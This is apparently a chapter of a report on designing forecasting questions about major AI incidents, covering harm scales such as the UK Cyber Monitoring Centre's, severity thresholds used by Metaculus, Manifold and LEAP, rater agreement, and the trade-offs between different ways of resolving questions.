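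Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* reports that the centre counts lost business, repairs and ransom payments as costs. It excludes fines, legal liability and harm to individuals, partly because nobody knows these amounts soon after an event. A committee of academics and security experts reviews the evidence in a half-day workshop and chooses the event's category. The committee aims to publish within 30 days but did not commit to that for 2025.

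The CMC rated two events that year. In the spring, hackers attacked the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op. Marks & Spencer's online sales fell to almost nothing, and shoppers spent 11% less per day at Co-op in the first 30 days. Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a 'Category 2 cyber hurricane', say UK experts* reports that the CMC estimated the cost at £270 million to £440 million and placed the event in Category 2. The CMC treated the two attacks as one event but left out an attack on Harrods because the CMC had too little information about its cause and the damage.

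At the end of August, another attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The CMC placed it in Category 3 and estimated its cost at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The CMC called it the most economically damaging cyber event ever to hit the UK, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. More than 5,000 other organizations lost money, many of them suppliers. The CMC warned that the estimate could change, for example if production took longer than expected to recover.

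Each rating came out about seven to eight weeks after the attack began. Jaguar Land Rover couldn't comment, so the CMC relied on public data and conversations with the company's suppliers. This took a team of four to six people more than a month, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US*. Leiserson praises the results but notes that the CMC still has to check its first estimates against later data. Victims and the firms that help them recover know the most about the costs but have little reason to share that information.

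The category can be clear even when the cost estimate is wide. In an earlier trial, the CMC gave Category 2 to an event that cost between £100 million and £1 billion, and the whole estimated range for the retail attacks falls within those limits. A forecasting question with a threshold of £350 million would have been almost impossible to resolve, because the CMC's middle estimate was £355 million.

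That earlier event was the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which processes blood tests for London hospitals. The attack delayed medical procedures and caused blood shortages. The committee's chair, Ciaran Martin, told Infosecurity Magazine that it was one of the most impactful cyberattacks on the UK in recent years, because it affected people in ways that the financial loss didn't capture. In the same trial, the 2023 attack on the file transfer service MOVEit ranked close to the bottom of the scale, although it exposed the personal data of about 64 million people worldwide. Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* notes that the most talked-about attacks didn't always do the most damage to the economy.

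The scale also doesn't cover near misses. Martin thinks an attack by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has already broken into American infrastructure, would be a Category 5 event. But the CMC wouldn't rate the threat until an attack caused losses in the UK.

### What carries over to AI

Question writers can borrow several features without waiting for new laws or institutions. They can fix a date for the final rating, set a time limit for counting deaths, ask about near misses separately, and use wide bands where they don't need a yes/no answer. Suppose each level of an AI scale covers a tenfold range of losses, and an estimate could be three times too high or too low. The highest possible loss is then nine times the lowest, so the event can fall into at most two neighboring levels. The answer to a question about whether it reached the higher level could still be unclear.

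Requiring an AI incident to meet two thresholds, as DORA does, could exclude some disasters. If an incident had to kill many people and also affect at least two countries, a failure that killed 500 people in one city would not count. A rule closer to that of INES might work better for disasters. INES sets the level by the highest of several ratings, so one very bad result is enough.

Other features depend on things that AI lacks. Radiation can be measured, and one isotope serves as a common unit for releases of different materials, but AI has no equivalent. The computing power behind a model is a poor guide to the harm it causes, since a small program that miscalculates drug doses can kill more people than a huge model that writes poetry. Money is the closest substitute, but the Synnovis attack shows how much harm a financial measure can miss. Even cyber events have no universal measure of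 impact, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*.

AI near misses are also difficult to rate the way INES rates nuclear ones. For many nuclear events, officials first work out the worst that could happen if every safety measure failed, then count the independent measures that were still working. They can work out the worst case because they know how much radioactive material a device contains. We could make a similar estimate for a robotaxi, which can hit only a limited number of people at once. But nobody knows the worst that a general-purpose model could do. And if the same model both writes a program and checks it for errors, the check may not be an independent safety measure.

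AI also lacks an equivalent of the air accident investigator. Wei and Heim describe the investigation and analysis of AI incidents as immature, and think independent databases may not be able to fix this. The gap is smaller where AI enters an industry that already has investigators. Annex 13 would still apply if an AI autopilot crashed an airliner, but it is less clear who would investigate if a chatbot gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice, or whether an investigator could see the conversations.

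Reporting duties for AI are also still patchy. Of the nine American industries that Wei and Heim studied, including nuclear power, aviation and dams, eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. For dams, even the independent database draws on government programs and engineers, while most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. INES is voluntary too, but national regulators oversee nuclear plants and would probably learn of a serious accident anyway.

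The CMC may therefore be the easiest of the five to copy, because it can rate an event without legal powers or the victim's cooperation. It plans to start a US version in 2027. An AI version could work well for visible failures, such as one that shut down factories or grounded flights, since outsiders can estimate the lost production. Rating harm that happens in private conversations would be difficult, because the AI company has most of the evidence and the victims may not know they have anything to report.

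## How much harm makes an AI incident major

AI has no unit of harm like the one for radiation, so question writers mostly measure AI disasters in deaths and dollars. They have to decide how many deaths or how much damage makes an incident major, and whether other harms count. In the thresholds compared below, one death counts as much as anywhere from $100,000 to $2 billion in damage, and few authors seem to have chosen that figure deliberately.

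### Harm that outsiders can verify

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from the Georgetown think tank CSET, divides AI harms into tangible and intangible. A harm is tangible if an outsider can verify it, like a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income. Nobody can observe intangible harm directly, although its effects may be visible. When a child watches a violent video and cries, an onlooker sees the tears but not the harm, and the video could have harmed the child without causing tears.

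One incident can cause both tangible and intangible harm. The Dutch tax authority used a system that wrongly flagged thousands of families for child-benefit fraud. The debts that followed were a tangible harm. The system also flagged immigrant families disproportionately, which was an intangible harm.

CSET's coders agreed most often about deaths and less often about intangible harm. One hard case was a Scottish soccer club's AI camera, which kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say it harmed the referee or the fans by distressing them. The coders also stopped trying to separate intangible harm that had happened from harm that might happen, because the line was unclear and the news reports lacked detail. A resolver with the same reports would have the same trouble, which is a good reason to base a threshold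 on deaths where possible.

CSET's method records whether harm happened, but not how bad it was. A scraped knee and the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, both count as harm to physical health. Hoffmann and Frase left severity for later work, and CSET stopped coding in June 2024 after nearly 300 incidents. The coding was careful but slow. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two people classified each incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed the results.

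### A scale from 1 to 5

The MIT AI Incident Tracker added grades for harm, which a language model assigns in two steps (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The model first reads the AI Incident Database's reports on an incident and lists the harms. In a separate request, it receives only that list and rates each kind of harm from 1 to 5. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the reports had led to wrong ratings.

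The original scale covers ten kinds of harm. These are the levels for four of them, in a version that MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, published for a survey of experts:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | A contained breach of basic data at most | Minor violations at most |
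| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
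| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

The other six are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, and violations of civil rights. The experts in the survey used the highest level that any kind of harm could reach, much as officials do with the nuclear scale. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* now has three more categories, for psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. It rates single incidents, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

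Level 4 covers a very wide range of physical harm. It would include both the 737 Max crashes and a pandemic that killed 900,000 people. The levels for harm to democracy seem oddly lenient, since election interference is "minor", the same level as a severe injury. The scale is easier to apply to financial losses. Wei and Heim mention an AI-assisted scam that cost $25.6 million, which would be at Level 3. About 39 such scams would add up to $1 billion.

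No level covers a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues, who ran the survey (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), had planned to start "catastrophic" at $10 billion. When they tested the scale, they found that some AI risks already cost more than that every year, so they raised the minimum to $100 billion but left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion.

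### How well raters agree

For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated each incident for all ten kinds of harm. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is conventionally labelled "fair", two steps below "substantial". The measure weights disagreements by their square, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

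This may understate how well the reviewers agreed. Most incidents cause only a few kinds of harm, so most ratings are 1, and two people would often agree by chance. If each reviewer gave 90 ratings of 1 and ten of 3, and four of the 3s matched, they would agree on 88% of the ratings but have a kappa of only 0.33. Still, a forecast about disasters depends on the high ratings, and in this example the reviewers would agree on only four of the 16 cases in which either saw substantial harm.

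Several of the eight language models in the study did at least as well as the reviewers on severity, but the comparison favored the models. The researchers compared each model with the answers the two reviewers agreed on after discussion, but compared the reviewers only with each other. Discussion removes some careless mistakes, so the agreed answers are easier to match. One of the best models on severity, Haiku 4.5, was the least consistent overall. When it classified the same incident three times, its answers matched only 69% of the time, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6.

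In earlier spot-checks, Mylius found that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents, mostly for harms that are hard to count. Agreement can be much higher when raters only have to judge what happened. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model and people decide whether incidents involved a particular chatbot harm, their agreement reached an ordinary kappa of 0.83, although the study tested one model only once. A forecasting question should therefore use the number of deaths in an event rather than its severity level.

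### Levels are not amounts

The levels 1 to 5 are also easy to misuse in calculations. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) points out that they only put harms in order. In the tracker's data from June 2026, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents were rated 1 for direct financial harm and ten were rated 5. Those ten could easily have cost more than all the others combined.

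Average severity can hide large differences in harm. On the survey's version of the scale, two losses at Level 3 total at most $200 million, while one loss at Level 1 and one at Level 5 total at least $100 billion, yet both pairs average Level 3. Saeri and colleagues ranked AI risks by average severity, and three of them tied at 3.49. But the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competition between developers.

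Giudici and colleagues use a measure designed to avoid this problem. They plot the levels' ranks against the share of incidents up to each level, then take the area under the curve. But because the ranks are evenly spaced, the area for six levels from 0 to 5 appears to equal (average level + 0.5) ÷ 6, so it would order the harms just as a simple average does.

### The thresholds in use

A yes/no question needs only one threshold to separate major incidents from minor ones. Metaculus has two questions about an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032. One requires 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the other requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth round used 50 deaths or $100 billion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks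 from AI* (2026).

Dividing the dollars by the deaths gives the exchange rate that each threshold implies:

| Threshold | Deaths | Or losses | Losses per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey (Saeri and colleagues) | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Carlini's question | Every 1,000 | Every $1 billion | $1 million |
| Manifold's $1 billion question | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Lower Metaculus question | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
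| California's SB 53 | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Upper Metaculus question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| LEAP survey | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. The thresholds in the middle of the table imply a similar ratio of dollars to deaths. Those at either end are so far from it that one of the two criteria hardly matters. Few accidents would cost $100 billion without killing 50 people, so LEAP's question is mostly about deaths. Even the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost only about $2.5 billion, 2.5% of LEAP's cost threshold. Saeri and colleagues' threshold is mostly about cost, because a disaster would usually cost $100 billion long before it killed a million people.

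The rate for SB 53 depends on how many victims survive. If an accident seriously injures nine people for every one it kills, it reaches 50 casualties with five deaths, and the rate becomes $200 million per death.

### What "or" does

Joining two harm thresholds with "or" makes a major incident more likely, since meeting either one is enough. If there is a 30% chance of 100 deaths, a 40% chance of $1 billion in damage, and a 20% chance of both, the chance of at least one is 30% + 40% − 20% = 50%. Forecasters who consider only deaths would be 20 percentage points too low.

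A question that asks for a minimum number of deaths or a minimum amount of damage doesn't add the two harms together. If an AI controller causes a factory explosion that kills 60 people and does $500 million in damage, it meets neither threshold in the lower Metaculus question. It would qualify on Manifold, where each death counts as $10 million of damage, because 60 × $10 million + $500 million = $1.1 billion. Adding the harms seems fairer, since this explosion is surely worse than one that does $1 billion in damage and hurts nobody. But the question writer must then openly put a price on a life, and the resolver needs a good estimate of the damage even when the death toll is clear.

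Question writers also have to decide which losses count. SB 53 counts property damage, so most of the Jaguar Land Rover losses, which came from stopped production, probably wouldn't qualify. Metaculus refers to "economic damage", which is much broader and could include lost business. Without a rule like Manifold's on share prices, the $1 trillion fall in technology shares after DeepSeek's release could count as a loss ten times LEAP's threshold.

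Inflation also matters when the deadline is far away. The Metaculus questions use 2021 dollars, so their thresholds rise with prices. If LEAP's $100 billion threshold stays fixed and prices rise by 2.5% a year, it will be worth about $55 billion in today's money by 2050.

### Why forecasts for 2031 range from 16% to 80%

In LEAP's ninth round, held from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, experts gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035, which implies an overall chance of 31% by that year. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that experts gave "a one-in-four chance" of such an event by 2031, without repeating the condition. If the condition still applies, the overall chance by 2031 is a quarter of 62%, or about 16%.

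The conditional figures fit together better, because a steady risk of about 4% a year would give 20% by 2031, 31% by 2035 and 62% by 2050. It seems less likely that the experts meant 25% outright, because they would then expect a 25% chance by 2031 and only six more points over the next four years.

Metaculus forecasters seem far more worried. In late 2025, the list of related questions beside dschwarz and will_aldred's question showed an 80% chance of reaching the lower threshold before 2032, or about 23% a year. The deadlines are nearly the same, so something else must explain the difference of 64 percentage points.

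LEAP has the lower threshold for deaths, at 50 rather than 100. Metaculus has the lower threshold for financial damage, at $1 billion rather than $100 billion. If these differences explained the whole gap between the forecasts, there would have to be at least a 64% chance of an AI malfunction that costs between $1 billion and $100 billion and kills fewer than 50 people. A faulty software update could do this, but 64% is a high probability for such an event.

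The upper Metaculus question provides a better check. Any event with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage also meets LEAP's threshold, so LEAP's event must be at least as likely as the upper Metaculus event. But Metaculus forecasters gave the upper event a 40% chance, while LEAP's experts gave theirs 16%, so the difference in thresholds can't explain the 24-point gap.

**The causal wording** should make the Metaculus figures lower than LEAP's, because Metaculus requires a malfunction. The two most common ways LEAP's forecasters expected the harm to happen were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. If half of LEAP's 16% comes from attacks and military uses, its experts would give a malfunction only about 8%.

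At least 24 of the 64 points therefore seem to come from differences in who answered, and the difference in thresholds explains at most the other 40. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so people who expect AI disasters may be overrepresented, while LEAP surveys a standing panel. The six months between the two sets of forecasts could also matter, but AI became more capable in that time, which should have raised LEAP's figure.

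The 24 points are uncertain. Only 41 people had forecast on the upper Metaculus question, compared with 141 on the lower one. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) reported that the upper question stood at 25% in October 2024. Using that figure would leave only nine points to explain, and none if LEAP's experts meant 25% outright. LEAP may also require stronger evidence that AI caused the harm.

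In July 2025, Manifold traders gave a 71% chance of an event with $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2030. This is close to the Metaculus figure, even though Manifold's question includes some attacks and the Metaculus one doesn't, so the wording on causes may have had little effect on these forecasters. But Manifold's figures for individual years are hard to believe. They rise from 53% by 2028 to 55% by 2029 and 71% by 2030, which implies a 4% risk in 2029 and a 36% risk in 2030.

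### Who expects what

LEAP's superforecasters gave a 70% chance by 2050, slightly more than the experts, while the public gave 35%. The superforecasters' answer is surprising because AI experts usually give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, as Saeri and colleagues note. Experts and superforecasters may agree that AI will cause an ordinary disaster and disagree mostly about whether it could cause an enormous one. FRI's earlier project found a similar split over whether AI would kill most of humanity.

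It's unclear why the public gave half the experts' figure. People may have pictured something much larger than 50 deaths when they read about a major AI disaster, or they may think that governments and companies will prevent one. If the first explanation is right, asking only about deaths, with a familiar comparison such as a bus or plane crash, should bring the two groups' figures closer together.

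### A catastrophe without a disaster

A survey by Saeri and colleagues appears to contradict LEAP's. They asked 272 AI experts, over three rounds in late 2025, to divide 100 points among the five severity levels for each risk they knew about. Assuming companies and governments took no extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The highest was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. Any single event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also meet LEAP's threshold, but a different group of experts gave only about a 16% chance that LEAP's threshold would be met.

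"Catastrophic" includes more than deaths and money. A total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy would also qualify, so an expert could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes they describe may not be equally bad, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

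The survey also asked about harm over five years, not in a single event. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, which would come to about $105 billion over five years, without counting crimes outside the United States. If AI played a part in most of this crime, a risk such as fraud could reach the catastrophic level through millions of small thefts. An expert who added up the losses would then give a much higher probability than one who imagined a single huge theft.

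The experts may also have been unusually worried. They rated only risks in their own fields, and some had nominated themselves for the survey.

Readers could easily misunderstand the results, because the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts the 18 risks at the top of its list of takeaways without defining "catastrophic" there. It would also be wrong to add the risks up as if they were independent, since the same event, such as a cyberattack by an AI system with dangerous capabilities, could fall under several headings. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but with overlap the real figure could be far lower.

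Forecast probabilities fall sharply when the threshold is a number of deaths alone. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier forecasting tournaments in which the estimated probability of AI killing about 800 million people by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. In LEAP's ninth round, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid.

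### When a threshold is too low or too high

With a low threshold, a forecast's outcome depends heavily on borderline cases, because many ordinary accidents reach the threshold. In *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, a forum user asked for help with a draft of the lower Metaculus question. Someone replied that people blamed more than 100 deaths on MCAS, the flight-control software in the 737 Max, and asked how much of it was AI. Each of the two 737 Max crashes killed more than 100 people, so if MCAS counted as AI, events of this size had already happened twice within five months.

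Users raised a similar doubt about Manifold's question. One wondered whether a chatbot had written the bug in the security company CrowdStrike's software that crashed millions of computers in July 2024. The question's creator said they would hesitate to blame AI if a human had reviewed and submitted the code, and that a year with only borderline events would resolve as N/A. Borderline events will become more common as more programmers use AI, so the question could resolve as N/A for many of the years it was meant to cover.

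Even with perfect rules, a low threshold soon stops being informative. Imagine that AI accidents with at least ten deaths happen four times a year on average, and that each tenfold increase in deaths makes them five times rarer. One forecaster knows these rates, and another thinks that every kind of accident is twice as frequent. The last column shows how much worse the second forecaster's Brier score would be on average:

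| Deaths in one accident | Accidents a year | Chance of at least one in five years | Average penalty for the second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 4 | Over 99.9% | Almost 0 |
| 100 or more | 0.8 | 98% | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.16 | 55% | 0.061 |
| 10,000 or more | 0.032 | 15% | 0.016 |
| 100,000 or more | 0.0064 | 3% | 0.0009 |

Both forecasters are almost certain that an accident will kill at least 100 people and think one that kills 100,000 is very unlikely, so their scores are nearly the same at either threshold. A threshold of 1,000 deaths is the most useful because the outcome is the hardest to guess. If the question covered one year instead of five, the best threshold would be 100 deaths, because the chance of an accident that large would be close to even, at 55%.

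Very high thresholds give almost no feedback unless a catastrophe happens, and by then the scores will matter little. If one person gives a 1% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 and another gives 0.08%, their Brier scores will both round to zero if it doesn't happen. Someone who trusted both forecasters equally beforehand should then be only 50.2% confident in the lower forecast.

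Forecasters can avoid relying on one threshold by answering several questions, such as whether an AI incident will kill at least 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 people by a given date. The questions with low thresholds would resolve yes fairly often, and the answers to the others would show how quickly a forecaster thinks the risk falls as the death toll rises. The probabilities must never increase with the threshold, because an incident that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

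Manifold has a ladder like this for AI disasters before 2029, and its traders once broke that rule by giving a 55% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 56% chance of at least 10,000. Someone could have paid 55 for a bet on at least 1,000 deaths and 44 for a bet against at least 10,000, and been sure to receive at least 100. But each question had fewer than 15 traders, and a profit of 1 gave them little reason to correct the error. A survey could prevent such errors by showing forecasters all the steps together and rejecting probabilities that rise with the death toll.

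Another option is to ask how likely each range of harm is, as Manifold's version of Carlini's question does. Traders there at one point gave a 64% chance that the worst AI incident by 2027 would cause fewer than 100 deaths and less than $100 million in damage. But the expected harm was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, nearly all of it from a 5% chance that the harm would exceed 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. There was very little trading, so the figures mean little, but the pattern is a problem for anyone choosing a threshold. A threshold of 100 deaths would separate the likely outcomes from each other but wouldn't show the chance of the extreme outcomes that account for almost all of the expected harm.

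## Who decides, and on what evidence

Even when a forecasting question has a clear threshold, someone has to decide whether an event reached it. Suppose the question is whether an AI cyberattack will kill at least 100 people before January 1, 2030. In November 2029, hackers shut down a hospital network and 130 patients die. Several newspapers call the attack "AI-powered". The government confirms the attack and the death toll but won't disclose what it knows about the hackers' tools, and a full investigation will take until 2031.

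If the question has to resolve in January 2030, the answer could depend on who decides:

| Who or what decides | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A named government agency | No | It hasn't confirmed that the hackers used AI |
| Credible news reports | Yes | Several newspapers call the attack "AI-powered" |
| An incident database | Yes, if allegations are enough for an entry | The newspapers have made the allegation |
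| The question's author | Unclear | The author may want stronger evidence |
| A panel of experts | Unclear | The experts have to vote before the investigation ends |
| A vote of token holders | Unclear | Voters earn money by agreeing with the majority |
| A language model | Probably Yes | It may accept the newspapers' description without checking |

### A named official source

The simplest method is to choose a source in advance and resolve the question by its announcement. This leaves little to argue about, but it fails if the source doesn't announce anything. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a contract on the betting site Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the rules accepted confirmation only from the US Department of Defense. The department told Tradesports that it would not comment,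 citing national security, and the contract resolved No. Someone who gave the launch a 90% chance would have a Brier score of 0.81, even though the launch happened.

The rule had turned a forecast of a launch into a forecast of a press statement. If there is a 60% chance of a launch and an 80% chance that the department would confirm it, the right forecast for the contract is 48%. Anyone who read that as the chance of a launch would underestimate it by 12 points. Gil doesn't think the rule was obviously bad, since the department's statements do seem to be related to North Korean launches.

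Sources can also stop publishing the data a question depends on. A Metaculus question about the average price of a ransomware kit in 2022 relied on a Microsoft report, but that year's report left the figure out. Metaculus normally allows an equivalent source, but it couldn't find one, so the question resolved as Ambiguous.

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* also warns against questions that depend on someone using particular words. One of its bad examples asks whether any US federal body will "conclude" that COVID-19 came from a lab. Officials under pressure tend to choose vague or mild words, and forecasters then argue about whether those words count. A question that requires a government to "conclude" that AI caused a disaster would have the same problem.

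### Credible news reports

News reports usually appear before official findings, and a resolver can compare several of them. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about attacks on infrastructure in 19 large economies before July 1, 2026. Credible reports only had to call the attack "AI-enabled", "AI-powered" or something similar, so the resolver didn't have to find out how the attackers had used AI. A government, a major security firm or a similar body also had to link the attack to a state. The final forecast was 4%, and the question resolved No.

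The weakness of this method is that journalists may repeat a label without checking it. A security firm that sells protection against AI attacks has a reason to call an attack "AI-powered", even if the hackers only used a chatbot to translate their emails.

The question by dschwarz and will_aldred about a disaster "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack raises the further problem of how many people have to agree. "Widely" could mean three newspapers or most of the world's security agencies. The question resolved No, so the 84 forecasters never had to find out which. According to Manifold's copy of the background text, nobody had directly attributed an attack on infrastructure to AI when the question was written. Because the No was easy to decide, we learned little about how well the wording would work in a real disaster.

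Sometimes the reports don't contain the fact needed to resolve a question. Metaculus asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some clearly did, and there were probably more than 100, but nobody could find good evidence of the number, so that question also resolved as Ambiguous.

### An incident database

A database gives the resolver a public record, sometimes with reasons for its classifications. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in its automated monitor, classifies the hacking as an AI incident on the grounds that AI was central to an attack that had already done harm by stealing sensitive data from several organizations.

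Less than eight months later, the monitor added the OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* (2026), which states that "no major AI-driven cyber incident has yet occurred". A resolver deciding whether a major AI cyberattack had happened could cite the monitor for either answer, although the two entries don't strictly contradict each other, because the theft of data may not have been "major". The second statement comes from an AI-generated summary, and the monitor warns users not to report the monitor's contents as the OECD's official views, so a question writer can't get an official finding from it.

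Databases that accept reports from the public can also be manipulated by people who bet on what they contain. Gil mentions a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Someone tried to influence the count by tipping Soulja Boy a couple of hundred dollars during a livestream and offering him more. A person who had bet on the number of AI incidents could similarly send a database every borderline story they could find.

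### The question's author

On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually resolves it. The author knows what the question was meant to capture and can explain it before anything happens, but may also have to invent rules along the way. Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* originally excluded only minor vandalism and damage from protests. In November 2025, the author added several rules:

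- An attack can count even if guards stop it before it does much damage.
- A cyberattack counts only if it aims to cause physical damage and at least partly succeeds.
- One person shooting at a building isn't enough.

In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. The author decided that the motive fitted the question but the attack wasn't serious enough to count. Anyone who forecast before November did so without most of the rules behind that decision.

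Authors also differ in how much proof they require. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* promised a strict standard for incidents "directly attributed to misaligned agent behavior". A trader replied that nothing would ever meet such a standard, and that the result would "say more about the resolver than the question". They suggested starting the question with "Will I believe that". That wording would at least be honest, but forecasters would be predicting one person's opinion.

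Metaculus staff resolve the site's public questions, and authors are not allowed to. The staff normally reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough. A question about a major AI incident could take days to resolve, so it needs a resolver with more time.

### A panel of experts

A panel can judge things no agency publishes, such as whether an engineer's review of an AI system's work was adequate. Parallel, a forecasting company, planned a "resolution council" for AI questions. Members would publicly pledge to answer to the best of their ability on a fixed date, then meet and vote. Parallel expected each batch of questions to take members about three hours, plus overhead. Members wouldn't have to justify their votes, which saves time but makes it hard for a forecaster to know whether they applied the criteria or their own views.

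Many of the questions in Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions* resolve by such a council's best estimate. One asks how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040, which it probably won't publish. Sempere doubts that a council would help with questions such as how much extinction risk a much larger training run would pose, because its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters.

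Even a simple event can be hard to judge. Gil describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly from lab-grown animal products for less than $100 by the end of 2021. One candidate was a company's test kitchen, which at first gave the food away. The bettors needed an arbiter, who reached a decision but wasn't certain it was correct.

### When forecasters predict a panel's opinion

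LEAP, the survey of AI experts, has used its own future panel as a resolver. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Because people may still disagree in 2030 about which one happened, LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would then choose each scenario. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which LEAP's report first described as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

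The forum user titotal, who credits another user with spotting the mistake, explains that this mixes up three quantities: the chance of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the share of panelists who will choose it. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is then 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. LEAP scores forecasts by their squared error, so this is the expert's best answer. An answer of 23% from an expert with the same view of the panel would imply only about a 5% chance of rapid progress.

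We can't use this arithmetic to correct the published figure, because we don't know what each expert expected of the panel or which question they thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, corrected the report. Its researcher Ezra Karger defended the method, partly because LEAP can score it. He also argued that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what the other panelists will say. But titotal points out that two people could both answer 50% for different reasons. One might think rapid progress has an even chance and trust the panel to recognize it, while the other might think panelists answer at random. titotal suggests asking for the chance of rapid progress directly and adding a question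 about the panel's answers for scoring, which seems better than either question alone.

### A vote of token holders

The prediction market Polymarket sends disputed results to people who hold a cryptocurrency token called UMA. They vote in proportion to the tokens they have staked, and voters in the minority lose a small part of their stake. This penalty should encourage honest voting, because the truth should be the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. But voters who expect the majority to be wrong can expect to lose money by voting honestly. Large holders also have a lot of influence. If only 20% of all tokens are used to vote, someone with 11% of all tokens can outvote everyone else.

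*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a June 2026 dispute over the word "permanent". The market required a permanent peace deal, and an interim agreement might not qualify. A month later, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covered a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding outcomes is open to manipulation. The allegation doesn't show that anyone has rigged a result, but a large bet on an AI disaster would give token holders a strong reason to try.

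### A language model, and how often questions fail

Bosse and colleagues used language models to resolve 1,499 questions that their system had written. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro, one with different instructions, searched the web and answered separately. They disagreed on 131 questions, which an agent based on Opus 4.5 then decided.

The human expert who checked 100 of the questions found four errors. The models had answered two questions incorrectly and had answered two others that they should have annulled. Used on their own, the Gemini agents would have annulled nothing, because they tended to accept Google's search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source.

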